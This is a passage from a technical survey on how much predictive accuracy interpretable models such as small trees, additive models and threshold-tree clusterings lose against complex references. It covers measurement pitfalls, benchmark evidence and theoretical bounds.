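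The bound can be loose. In the games where no action is always worse than another, the lookup table predicted 41% of choices wrongly, the economic model 49%, and the baseline 66%. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried bagged decision trees, which average many trees trained on random resamples of the data, and these got 45% wrong. The economic model is 68% complete when measured against the lookup table, but it would have seemed 81% complete against the bagged trees. Without repeated inputs, nobody would have known that 81% was too high. A better machine-learning model can tighten the bound, but we still wouldn't know how much further it might fall.

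### Equal tuning

Most models have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the depth of a tree or the number of trees in a collection. If the researcher tunes one model carefully and leaves the other at its default settings, the ratio partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

For most methods, Erickson and colleagues tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They scored each one by eight-fold cross-validation, which means they split the training data into eight parts, trained on seven, checked the predictions on the eighth, and repeated this until every part had served as the check. They also tested an ensemble, a weighted average of the models produced by different settings.

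| Method | Improvability, default settings | Improvability, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (additive model) | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| LightGBM | 13.3% | 8.3% |

The tuned additive model and an untuned LightGBM are almost level, at 14.4% and 13.3%. With equal tuning, they differ by about six points.

Giving the simple model and the reference equal effort sometimes means treating them differently. The additive model's 14.4% comes from an average of many additive models, which would be harder to read than one, and an average of ten short trees is no longer a short tree. The researcher should therefore tune the simple model as thoroughly as the reference but keep the final version within the size limit. The reference has no size limit and can use any ensemble a practitioner would use.

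Foundation models need the same care because many average several predictions for each case by default. *FTFM* (2026) compared leading models both without averaging and with each model's own averaging method, and concluded that performance depends on the quality of the averaging.

Putting too little effort into the simple model has the opposite effect and exaggerates how much predictive performance a readable model loses. On the baseball data, Afrabandpey and colleagues tested an older method, BATrees, which imitates a large collection of trees with a single tree. The single tree had an error of 1,020 and the collection had 756, an error ratio of 1.35. Their own method produced a ten-leaf tree with an error of 755, a ratio of 1.00 with the same collection. Errors varied by roughly 70 to 80 between runs, much less than the difference between the two trees. A researcher who had tried only BATrees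 would have blamed the extra error on using a single tree.

### Untouched test data

The test data should not influence the settings or the choice of reference. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally accurate references on the same 3,000 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that for any two of them, exactly one is right on 12% of the cases. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.63 percentage points, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points (0.63 / √2) around their shared level. The highest of 20 such scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points, too high, and this advantage would disappear on fresh data. If a tree is really 2.3 points behind, the error would enlarge the apparent gap by more than a third.

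Improvability has this bias because it defines the best method for each data set as the one with the lowest test error. It is fairer to choose the reference by its cross-validation score on the training data and use the test data only for the final comparison.

TabArena separates tuning from testing by nesting one cross-validation inside another. The outer one sets aside a third of the data for testing, and the inner one uses the remaining two thirds for tuning. Erickson and colleagues repeat this over 30 splits for smaller data sets and 9 for larger ones. When they replaced the inner cross-validation with a single validation set, every model did worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that average many predictions internally.

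If a foundation model is trained on real tables, they may include the test data, which would make the reference model look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues largely avoided this risk by training theirs only on artificial tables.

### An interval for the ratio

Even a fair comparison depends on which cases are in the test set. On the home-loan test set of about 3,000 applications, the tree was 71.1% accurate and XGBoost 73.4%. Because both models classified the same applications, the uncertainty in the gap depends on the share that exactly one of them got right. Dhurandhar and colleagues don't report this share. If it were 12%, XGBoost alone would be right on 7.15% of the applications and the tree alone on 4.85%, a gap of 2.3 points.

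With d for the share of cases that only one model gets right, g for the gap and n for the number of cases, the standard error of the gap is

√((d − g²) / n) = √((0.12 − 0.023²) / 3,000) = 0.0063

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 1.2 points, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 3.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of applicants would give a margin of almost 2.3 points, and the interval would barely exclude zero. If the assumed 12% were instead 20%, the 1.2-point margin would grow to 1.6 points.

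According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), TabArena fixes every split before evaluation and records each method's test predictions. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of cases where only one of two models was right instead of guessing it.

To estimate the ratio's standard error, each model is given a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. The difference for each case is the tree's score minus the estimated ratio times XGBoost's score. The standard error of the average difference, divided by the ratio's denominator, approximates the standard error of the ratio. Before division, the margin of error is about 1.2 points for both retained performance and retention above a 50% baseline. For retained performance, dividing by XGBoost's accuracy of 73.4 gives 0.017. For retention above the baseline, the denominator is only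 23.4, which gives 0.051.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 2.3 points | 1.1 to 3.5 points |
| Retained performance | 0.969 | 0.952 to 0.985 |
| Error ratio | 1.09 | 1.04 to 1.14 |
| Retention above a 50% baseline | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The interval for performance retained above the baseline is three times as wide as the one for total retained performance, although both are calculated from the same predictions on the same applications. The tree could lose between 5% and 15% of XGBoost's advantage over a coin toss.

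This approximation works well when the denominator is large compared with its uncertainty. Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios, doesn't need that condition. Its interval contains every ratio consistent with the data. Here that interval is 0.852 to 0.954 for retention above the baseline, almost the same as the approximation gives. The two methods would differ greatly if XGBoost were only one point more accurate than a coin toss. The margin of error on its accuracy would then be about 1.8 points, so its true advantage could be zero, and Fieller's method would give no finite interval.

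Another option is the bootstrap, which also works for scores such as AUC that are not simple averages over cases. The researcher draws 3,000 applications at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep the two models' predictions for an application together to preserve the advantage of the paired comparison.

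All these intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test cases. A tree trained on a different sample of past applicants might have different branches and a different accuracy. To include this variation, the researcher must repeat the training and tuning on several splits and calculate the ratio for each. The spread of these ratios is only a rough guide because the splits share much of their training data. Separate error bars for the two models are even less useful. In the lottery experiment, the errors of prospect theory and the lookup table differed by 2.85, which is smaller than the standard error of either (4.18 and 3.00). But some test portions are probably harder for both predictors, and a paired comparison would cancel this shared variation.

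## How much accuracy simple models give up on tabular data

In published comparisons on tabular data, good additive models usually predict about as well as large tree ensembles, or slightly worse. Single small trees and linear models tend to lose more accuracy, and the loss varies widely between data sets. Most of this evidence predates the strongest tabular foundation models, which have raised the accuracy that simple models are compared against.

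### The dispute and the FICO challenge

Many researchers and practitioners expect a readable model to predict noticeably worse than a complex one. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off for lenders between logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and large collections of decision trees, which predict better but are harder to interpret. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners prefer to keep an accurate black box and explain it afterwards. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) charts the trade-off but calls the chart tentative and adds that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate.

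Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful inputs, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests (averages of many randomised trees) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, so researchers have an incentive to pick favourable data sets and to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

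Rudin's lending example is a 2018 challenge named after the credit-scoring company FICO. The challenge used the same home-equity applications as Dhurandhar and colleagues, and its organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and five co-authors instead built an additive model, which won one of the challenge's prizes. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on these data.

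This seems to conflict with Dhurandhar and colleagues' finding that a plain decision tree was 2.3 points less accurate than XGBoost on the same data. The most likely reason is the choice of readable model. An additive model can use every input for every applicant, while a single tree checks only the inputs along one branch. If so, an additive model retains about 100% of the black box's accuracy on these applications and a tree about 97%. But Rudin gives no scores for the challenge, and with about 3,000 test cases, a true difference of one point could easily look like no difference.

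Rudin also compares two ways to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. This is weak evidence about how much accuracy readable models give up, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and, as she notes, would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also observes that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods seem to predict re-arrest about equally well, which is more relevant.

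A comparison on a fixed data set can also miss a benefit of readable models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the original data. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved performance significantly. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models with inputs developed through this process. A black box could also benefit from the corrected data, but a performance ratio calculated on the original data would leave out this improvement.

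Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods for the same task. Anyone could then calculate retained performance and judge whether the black box was worth using.

### Very small models on 90 data sets

*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* measured how much accuracy readable models give up on 90 real and simulated data sets, each with two possible outcomes. The readable models were decision trees with at most 7 leaves, logistic regressions with at most 7 coefficients, and sets of at most 7 rules. The limit of 7 comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

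The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines that separated the two outcomes with a curved boundary. Trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes. The researchers tuned each model by cross-validation on three quarters of a data set and tested it on the rest. They compared the best black box with the best readable model on accuracy and on the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

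The best black box had the higher F1 score on 62 of the 90 data sets, and the best readable model matched or beat it on the other 28. The relative gap was small for most data sets, so retained performance was not far below 1 on most of the 62. The black box scored much higher on a few data sets, and the readable model scored much higher on a few others.

The researchers picked the best black box and the best readable model by test score, from up to six kinds of black box but only three kinds of readable model. Chance was therefore more likely to inflate the best black-box score. But the study included no boosted trees, which are often the strongest conventional method for tabular data, so some of the black-box reference scores were probably too low.

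The study also compared readable models trained directly on the data with stand-ins trained on the predictions of the best black box. The stand-ins came from the same three classes, plus two others: Trepan, which builds a tree by querying a black box, and RuleFit, a linear model that uses rules as some of its inputs. The stand-ins predicted the true outcomes slightly better on average than the directly trained models (p = 0.003). This advantage appeared on the 62 data sets where a black box had performed best, but the difference was not significant on the other 28 (p = 0.20).

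A bank whose small tree is less accurate than XGBoost could therefore try training the tree on XGBoost's predictions before rejecting it. The researchers suggest that the black box may filter out noise that would make a small model less accurate. Some of the advantage may also be due to chance, because the comparison used the best of five kinds of stand-in but the best of only three kinds of directly trained model.

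### Additive models

A limit of seven elements is strict. An additive model can be much larger and still let a reader examine the inputs one at a time.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other methods on 20 tabular data sets, ten with two possible outcomes and ten with a numerical outcome. Two of the other methods, decision trees and linear or logistic regression, were classical and readable. The other five were black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, a standard neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The search for good settings, with cross-validation, took 68,500 model runs.

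Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This claim is modest because it requires only that some interpretable models predict about as well as the black boxes. The comparison includes seven additive models, so one of them may match the best black box on a given data set partly by luck. In practice, a user such as a bank has to choose its model before it knows the test scores.

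The study also rated interpretability on six criteria, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists as additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and visualizability. These all describe the form of a model, and none measures whether a person who looked at the curves could predict what the model would do.

*InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software that contains the EBM, gives AUC scores on five data sets. Retained performance, here a model's AUC divided by that of XGBoost or a random forest, whichever was better, ranged from 0.99 to 1.03 for the EBM and from 0.95 to 1.01 for logistic regression. On the data set where logistic regression did worst, it scored 0.804, against 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.851 for the EBM, so it kept 87% of XGBoost's advantage over random guessing. The relation between inputs and outcome there was apparently too complicated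 for a straight-line formula but not for a sum of curves and pair terms.

These figures come from the EBM's developers. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the comparison on census income data and reports an AUC of 0.928 for the EBM, 0.927 for XGBoost and 0.907 for logistic regression. However, it takes its baseline results from the EBM software's documentation.

The benchmark by Erickson and colleagues is more independent and less favourable to the EBM. Its June 2025 improvability figures are 14.4% for the tuned EBM and 8.3% for tuned LightGBM, which implies that the EBM's error was about 7% higher than LightGBM's (0.917 / 0.856 ≈ 1.07).

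Applied studies have found similar results for neural networks. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviewed 143 papers comparing the two methods on 430 data sets. It found no consistent winner on the most common metrics, R², AUC and root mean squared error. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. The review covers far more data sets than any single experiment here, but the original researchers chose the data and tuned the models in their own ways. It also doesn't show how the additive models would have compared with boosted trees.

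### The price of adding pairs of inputs

Some additive models include terms for several pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each term as a heatmap. These terms make the model longer, but they capture effects that a sum of single-input curves misses, such as debt that is risky only for people with a low income.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an additive model with a term for every pair of inputs on the 300 data sets of the TALENT benchmark. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numerical outcomes. It ranked 7th of 32 both on data sets with two possible outcomes and on those with more than two. They describe these ranks as in the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it. They used the same settings for every data set, so tuning might have improved the results.

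Dimitriadis and colleagues also measure the size of each method's gain or loss, which a rank doesn't give. They subtract a standard neural network's score from the method's score and divide the difference by the network's score, which equals retained performance minus 1. On average, their model scored only slightly higher than the network, so its retained performance relative to the network was a little above 1. Its results varied across data sets about as much as those of the leading methods, including CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost.

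Without the pairs of inputs, the model did less well on the data sets tested. But with 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs to inspect in addition to the 20 curves. Some of the fitted curves and maps also bent in regions with no data, and a reader can't tell from the plot whether such a bend is a real pattern.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in the EBM and in NODE-GAM, a neural-network version, are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know about the subject. To make them easier to interpret, Koike restricts each pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six data sets, the restricted model predicted about as well as standard additive models and slightly less well than models with unrestricted pair terms.

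*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) ran the EBM without its pair terms on 55 data sets to save computing time, and acknowledges that this may understate the EBM's performance. Two papers that report results for "the EBM" may therefore have tested models of quite different size and accuracy.

### Stronger reference models

Billa and colleagues, whose own study has no complex reference model, point out that most benchmarks concentrate on general-purpose algorithms rather than interpretable ones. This is still a problem. *OmniTabBench* (2026), for example, represents the field with boosted trees, neural networks and the foundation model TabPFN. Such a benchmark can show that complex models have improved, but not how much less accurate an interpretable model now is.

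The most accurate models for credit risk, against which simpler models are compared, have clearly improved. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 data sets for predicting default, and the higher R² on 6 of 7 data sets for predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. A 2018 finding that an additive model matched the best black box on loan data may no longer hold against today's best model.

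Medical data sets can likewise go from showing no loss of accuracy to showing a clear one. Rudin cites research that predicted type 2 diabetes from insurance claims as an example of logistic regression performing as well as deep neural networks. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares logistic regression with several complex models, including a version of TabPFN with additional training. On a breast cancer data set, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.852. The table compares this score with four possible references.

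| Reference model | Reference AUC | Retained performance | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.773 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.820 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| CatBoost | 0.830 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| TabPFN with additional training | 0.886 | 0.96 | 1.30 |

On these data, logistic regression ranks 30% more pairs of patients in the wrong order than the foundation model does. A researcher who had compared it only with the three tree-based methods would have concluded that it gave up no accuracy.

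One data set can't establish how often this happens, and results from very small data sets are unreliable. On another data set in the same paper, logistic regression scored a perfect 1.000 and the foundation model 0.976. Scores on that data set differ by multiples of about 0.024, or 1 in 42, so the test set probably contained only a couple of dozen cases. A single pair of cases ranked in the wrong order would then account for the whole difference.

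In the broader benchmark by Erickson and colleagues, the EBM's error was about 1.17 times the best error in June 2025 and perhaps 1.3 times by October 2026, though luck may explain part of the increase. Both ratios compare the EBM with the best method for each data set, as if someone knew that method in advance, so they overstate the loss relative to any single reference model.

### Differences between data sets

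A simple model's average loss in accuracy over many data sets can be small even if it loses a lot on a few of them. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) reports AUC scores for several readable models and XGBoost on four small data sets. The additive model in the table has one smooth curve per input and no terms for pairs of inputs.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Additive model | XGBoost | Retained by logistic regression | Retained by additive model |
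|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.555 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 1.005 |
| Cancer | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.913 | 0.997 |
| Breast | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.002 | 0.997 |
| Diabetes | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.847 | 1.004 | 1.018 |

Logistic regression retains 90% of XGBoost's AUC on average, but the loss varies widely across data sets. Logistic regression loses nothing on two of them and keeps only 18% of XGBoost's advantage over random guessing on the banana data.

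The additive model loses nothing relative to XGBoost on the banana data, where XGBoost's score is a suspect reference. An EBM with pair terms reached an AUC of 0.957, far above XGBoost's 0.800. XGBoost can also combine inputs and should have been able to find the same pattern, but it scored the same as an EBM without pair terms, which suggests that its settings prevented it from combining inputs. Measured against 0.957, the additive model in the table retains 0.84 of the AUC and about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. The paper proposes a new kind of readable model, so its XGBoost results may reflect the uneven tuning that Rudin criticizes, here to the disadvantage of the black box.

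Very easy data sets distort averages in the other direction. On one set of wine data in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, all seven methods have an AUC of 1.000, so every simple model has a retained performance of 1. A benchmark with many such data sets would make the typical loss look small even if simple models did much worse on the harder ones. A bank would learn more from the share of data sets on which a simple model loses more than a stated amount, such as 5% of the reference's advantage over the baseline, than from the average.

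### Images and text

None of these comparisons covers images or text. Rudin limits her claim to meaningful inputs and accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. A single pixel means nothing, so a tree or an additive model that used pixels as inputs would be both inaccurate and hard to read. *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* restricts its conclusions to tabular data and notes that researchers often consider the accuracy gap between simple and complex models unbridgeable for images and text.

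Rudin nevertheless describes image classifiers that are partly interpretable and almost as accurate as ordinary ones. To identify a bird, such a network compares parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or feathers of a certain species, and adds up the similarities. A user can see which parts it matched. But a deep neural network still calculates the similarities, so people can't read the whole classifier, and its accuracy can't be compared with the performance that a short tree or a sum of curves retains.

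## What theory says about the size of the accuracy cost

In published comparisons, simple models sometimes lose no accuracy and sometimes lose most of the reference model's advantage over guessing. Learning theory allows for both. A simple model must lose accuracy when no model in its class comes close to the true pattern and the complex model has enough data to learn that pattern. When data are scarce or outcomes are noisy, the simple model may predict as well as the complex one or better.

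### Two parts of a model's error

Theorists can analyse this cost without defining interpretability. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, assume only that someone has sorted the available models into readable and unreadable ones before seeing the training data. Insisting on a readable model then means searching a subset of the original class. In their analysis, the learner always picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Its test error has two parts:

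test error = best error in the class + estimation error

A model class's best error is the lowest error any of its models would have on unlimited new cases. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample. Restricting the class to readable models can't lower the best error, because the larger class already contained them. It usually lowers the estimation error, because fewer models are left that could fit the training data by luck. The net accuracy cost is the rise in the best error minus the fall in the estimation error, so it can be positive, negative or zero.

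Suppose the best error is 20% in the complex class and 22% in the simple class. With 1,000 training cases, estimation error adds 6 points in the complex class and 2 points in the simple class. Both estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training cases n grows.

| Training cases | Simple model's error | Complex model's error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 + 2 = 24% | 20 + 6 = 26% | 0.92 |
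| 4,000 | 22 + 1 = 23% | 20 + 3 = 23% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 22 + 0.2 = 22.2% | 20 + 0.6 = 20.6% | 1.08 |

A bank that finds no accuracy loss with 1,000 past applications could therefore find one after collecting 100,000. With unlimited data, only the 2-point difference in best error would remain.

The 1/√n rate comes from a standard upper limit on estimation error, which is proportional to √(v/n). Here v is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible set of answers. A smaller class never has a larger v, but it can still have the larger estimation error. If a class contains a nearly perfect model, its limit can shrink much faster, as v/n. Ignoring constants, the limit at 10,000 cases is 100/10,000, or 1%, for a complex class with v = 100 that contains such a model, and √(4/10,000), or 2%, for a simple class with v = 4 that doesn't.

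Tabular foundation models may also reduce the simple model's advantage on small samples, because their pretraining could keep their estimation error low despite their complexity.

Even when a readable model would lose no accuracy, finding it may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions, which answers "yes" if every condition on at least one list holds. Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably learn a rule in this form in a time that stays manageable as the number of inputs grows, provided a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. An algorithm can quickly learn an accurate rule in a different form, a single list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition holds if at least one of three alternatives is true. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs, each alternative can be any of 40 input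 values, which gives 40³, or 64,000, possible conditions, and the resulting list may be too long to read.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is at most a chosen margin θ above the lowest in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. If θ is one percentage point, any readable model in the set makes at most one more mistake per hundred training cases than the best model.

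Semenova and colleagues first treat the readable models as a random sample from the complex class to show why a large set of good models is likely to contain a readable one. Suppose the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are almost as good as the best on unlimited new cases. A random sample of 526 models has about a 0.5% chance (0.99⁵²⁶) of missing all the good ones. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models to make a miss about as unlikely. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose readable models at random and can't check how many models are good on unlimited new cases.

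Another of their theorems, which doesn't need random sampling, assumes that the loss changes only gradually as a model's predictions change and that every model in the Rashomon set has a readable model close to it. Under these assumptions, larger Rashomon sets contain a larger number of readable models. However, the second assumption accounts for much of the result, since a readable model close enough to the best complex one would be nearly as accurate even if the set were small.

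That assumption can also be hard to meet with a model short enough to read. A decision tree divides the cases into regions and makes one prediction for each. For one standard family of functions, the limit on the tree's error is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the limit takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many regions. This limit applies to a fixed division into regions, and a tree that places its cuts well may need far fewer.

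Researchers can rarely count the models in a Rashomon set, but Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple check. If several different machine-learning methods predict about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 data sets they tried, as they enlarged the class, for example by allowing deeper trees, the lowest training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or grew. Beyond some point, the error barely changed and the ratio shrank. They propose choosing the class at this turning point, which would give a bank another way to set its depth limit.

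### Noisy outcomes

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise in the outcomes helps explain why Rashomon ratios are often large. Whether a borrower repays, for example, depends partly on later events that a loan application cannot record. The four steps of their argument have different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case | Proof for several kinds of noise |
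| More variable losses widen the gap between training and test error | Proof that an upper limit on the gap rises |
| An analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class | Experiments in which cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
| A larger share of the simpler class is close to that class's best model | Proof for complete decision trees under two assumptions, and measurements on 19 data sets |

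The first step can be checked by hand. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If a researcher flips 20% of the outcomes at random, the model is wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19. The proof of the fourth step assumes that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that some inputs are too poor to produce a good tree on their own.

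Semenova and colleagues infer that when a large share of models are good, an even simpler good model is likely to exist. They have not proved this for the model classes people actually read, and the inference relies on the assumptions of the 2019 theorems. They also state that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and found that the number of near-best trees of depth 4 rose on average. They prove the link directly for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, but only for noise in the inputs.

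Noise also narrows the accuracy gap between fixed models. If a share ρ of the outcomes flips at random, a model's expected accuracy changes from A to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A, so differences in accuracy are multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 20%, the home-loan tree's accuracy would fall from 71.1% to 62.7% and XGBoost's from 73.4% to 64.0%. The gap would shrink from 2.3 to 1.4 points, retained performance would rise from 0.969 to 0.978, and the error ratio would fall from 1.09 to 1.04. But retention above a coin toss would still be 0.90, because noise shrinks its numerator and denominator by the same factor. A bank with noisy data would therefore make fewer extra mistakes by switching to the tree, even though the tree captures no more of the pattern than before.

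A high Rashomon ratio alone doesn't show that a simple model is accurate, because it compares models only with the best in their own class. Suppose the outcome is "yes" exactly when an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and all combinations of inputs are equally common. A decision tree of depth 9 leaves at least one input unchecked on every branch, so it is right only half the time. The Rashomon ratio for these trees is 1 because they are all equally accurate, even though none is better than guessing. A tree of depth 10 can be perfect but needs 1,024 leaves, and very few trees of that depth come close. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, although most real tabular data sets seem to have many good models.

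Small trees lose all their predictive power here, even though the rule "an odd number of yeses" is short and easy to understand. The loss comes from defining readable models as small trees.

### Models built in readable steps

The arguments so far treat every model as either readable or unreadable. *The Price of Interpretability* instead ranks models by how a person might read them, one piece at a time. A step could change one coefficient of a linear model, split one leaf of a tree, or divide one cluster in two. A path starts from an empty model and reaches the final model through a series of such steps. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the errors after each step, the path's interpretability loss after K steps is

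L = w·c₁ + w²·c₂ + … + w^K·c_K

A lower L means a more readable path, and a model's L is the lowest of any path that leads to it. The user chooses the positive weight w, and each value gives a different measure. A very large w favours models with the fewest steps, which for a linear model means the fewest non-zero coefficients. A very small w favours paths whose early steps are as accurate as possible.

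The paper's example predicts a child's age from height and body weight, both standardised. The most accurate formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The negative coefficient on body weight is puzzling on its own, because heavier children tend to be older. The table compares two paths to this formula with a "greedy" path, which maximises accuracy at each step.

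| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | L if w = 1 | L if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 × height, then body weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| −0.94 × body weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Greedy | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

Starting with body weight is the worst choice under both measures because its first step predicts worse than the empty model, whose error is 2.04. The greedy path has the lowest L when w = 1. When w = 10, starting with 2.12 × height is better because the final error counts for more.

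Plotting the lowest achievable error against L shows the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. For w = 1, the empty model has an L of 0 and an error of 2.04. Using height alone reduces the error to 0.42, with an L of 0.42. The most accurate formula has an error of 0.25, but its L is about 1.28 for a three-step path that sets the height coefficient, adds body weight and then corrects the height coefficient. Most of the improvement comes from the first step, and a user can decide whether the rest is worth reading the extra steps.

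This measure can distinguish between models with the same number of parts. In a sample of 50 iris flowers, two decision trees each had three splits and misclassified two flowers, but only one was already fairly accurate after its first split. The measure ranks that tree as more readable.

The paper also starts from an existing model instead of an empty one. The starting model predicted average test scores in Californian schools using only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097, which is 1.02 times that of the best linear model. The first step, adding average local income, didn't reduce the error, but it prepared for later steps that did.

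The curve depends on what counts as a step and on the value of w. The paper includes no experiment with readers, so the idea that people find a model easier to understand when its intermediate versions predict well remains an assumption.

### Clustering, where the ratio has proven limits

For prediction, the loss has no general limit. In the odd-number example, restricting trees to depth 9 raises the error from 0% to 50%, so the ratio of the two errors has no finite value. Theorists have proved limits for clustering, which divides cases into k groups of similar cases and has no outcome to predict.

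The cost of a clustering depends on how far the cases are from the centres of their groups. In k-medians, the cost of a case is the sum of its absolute differences from the centre on each input. In k-means, it is the squared straight-line distance. The boundaries of the lowest-cost groups can combine many inputs, which makes them hard to describe. A threshold tree is easier to read. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) defines it as a tree that compares one input with a threshold at each split. The tree has exactly k leaves, one for each group.

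price of explainability = cost of the best threshold-tree clustering / cost of the best unrestricted clustering

Suppose eight customers answer three yes-or-no questions, each with a different combination of answers, and a shop wants two groups. The best k-medians clustering separates customers with mostly yeses from those with mostly noes, with centres at all yeses and all noes. Two customers match their centre exactly and the other six differ from their centre on one answer, so the cost is 6.

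A tree with two leaves can split the customers on only one question. If it uses the first, the four customers who answered "no" differ from a centre of three noes by 0, 1, 1 and 2 answers, a total of 4. The other group also totals 4, and splitting on either of the other questions gives the same result. The tree's total is therefore 8, compared with 6 for the best division without a tree, so the price of explainability is 8/6, or 1.33. For k-means on the same data, the price is 1, because splitting on one question gives a sum of squared distances of 4 and no other division gives less. The split into mostly yeses and mostly noes gives 4.5.

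The general results concern the highest price of explainability that any data set with k groups can have. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) posed the question and gave the first bounds. Its algorithm starts from a good unrestricted clustering and repeatedly makes the cut that separates the fewest cases from their centres. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) proved upper bounds that *SpEx* (2025) still reports as the best known.

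| Bound on the highest price | First bounds, 2020 | Tightest known |
|---|---|---|
| k-medians, upper | Proportional to k | 1 + H |
| k-medians, lower | Proportional to log k | About ln k |
| k-means, upper | Proportional to k² | Proportional to k ln ln k |
| k-means, lower | Proportional to log k | Proportional to k |

Here H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). For k-medians, the price is therefore at most 2 for two groups, 3.83 for ten and 6.18 for a hundred. The lower bound means that on some data sets every threshold tree has a price of almost ln k, so the upper bound can't be improved much for large k.

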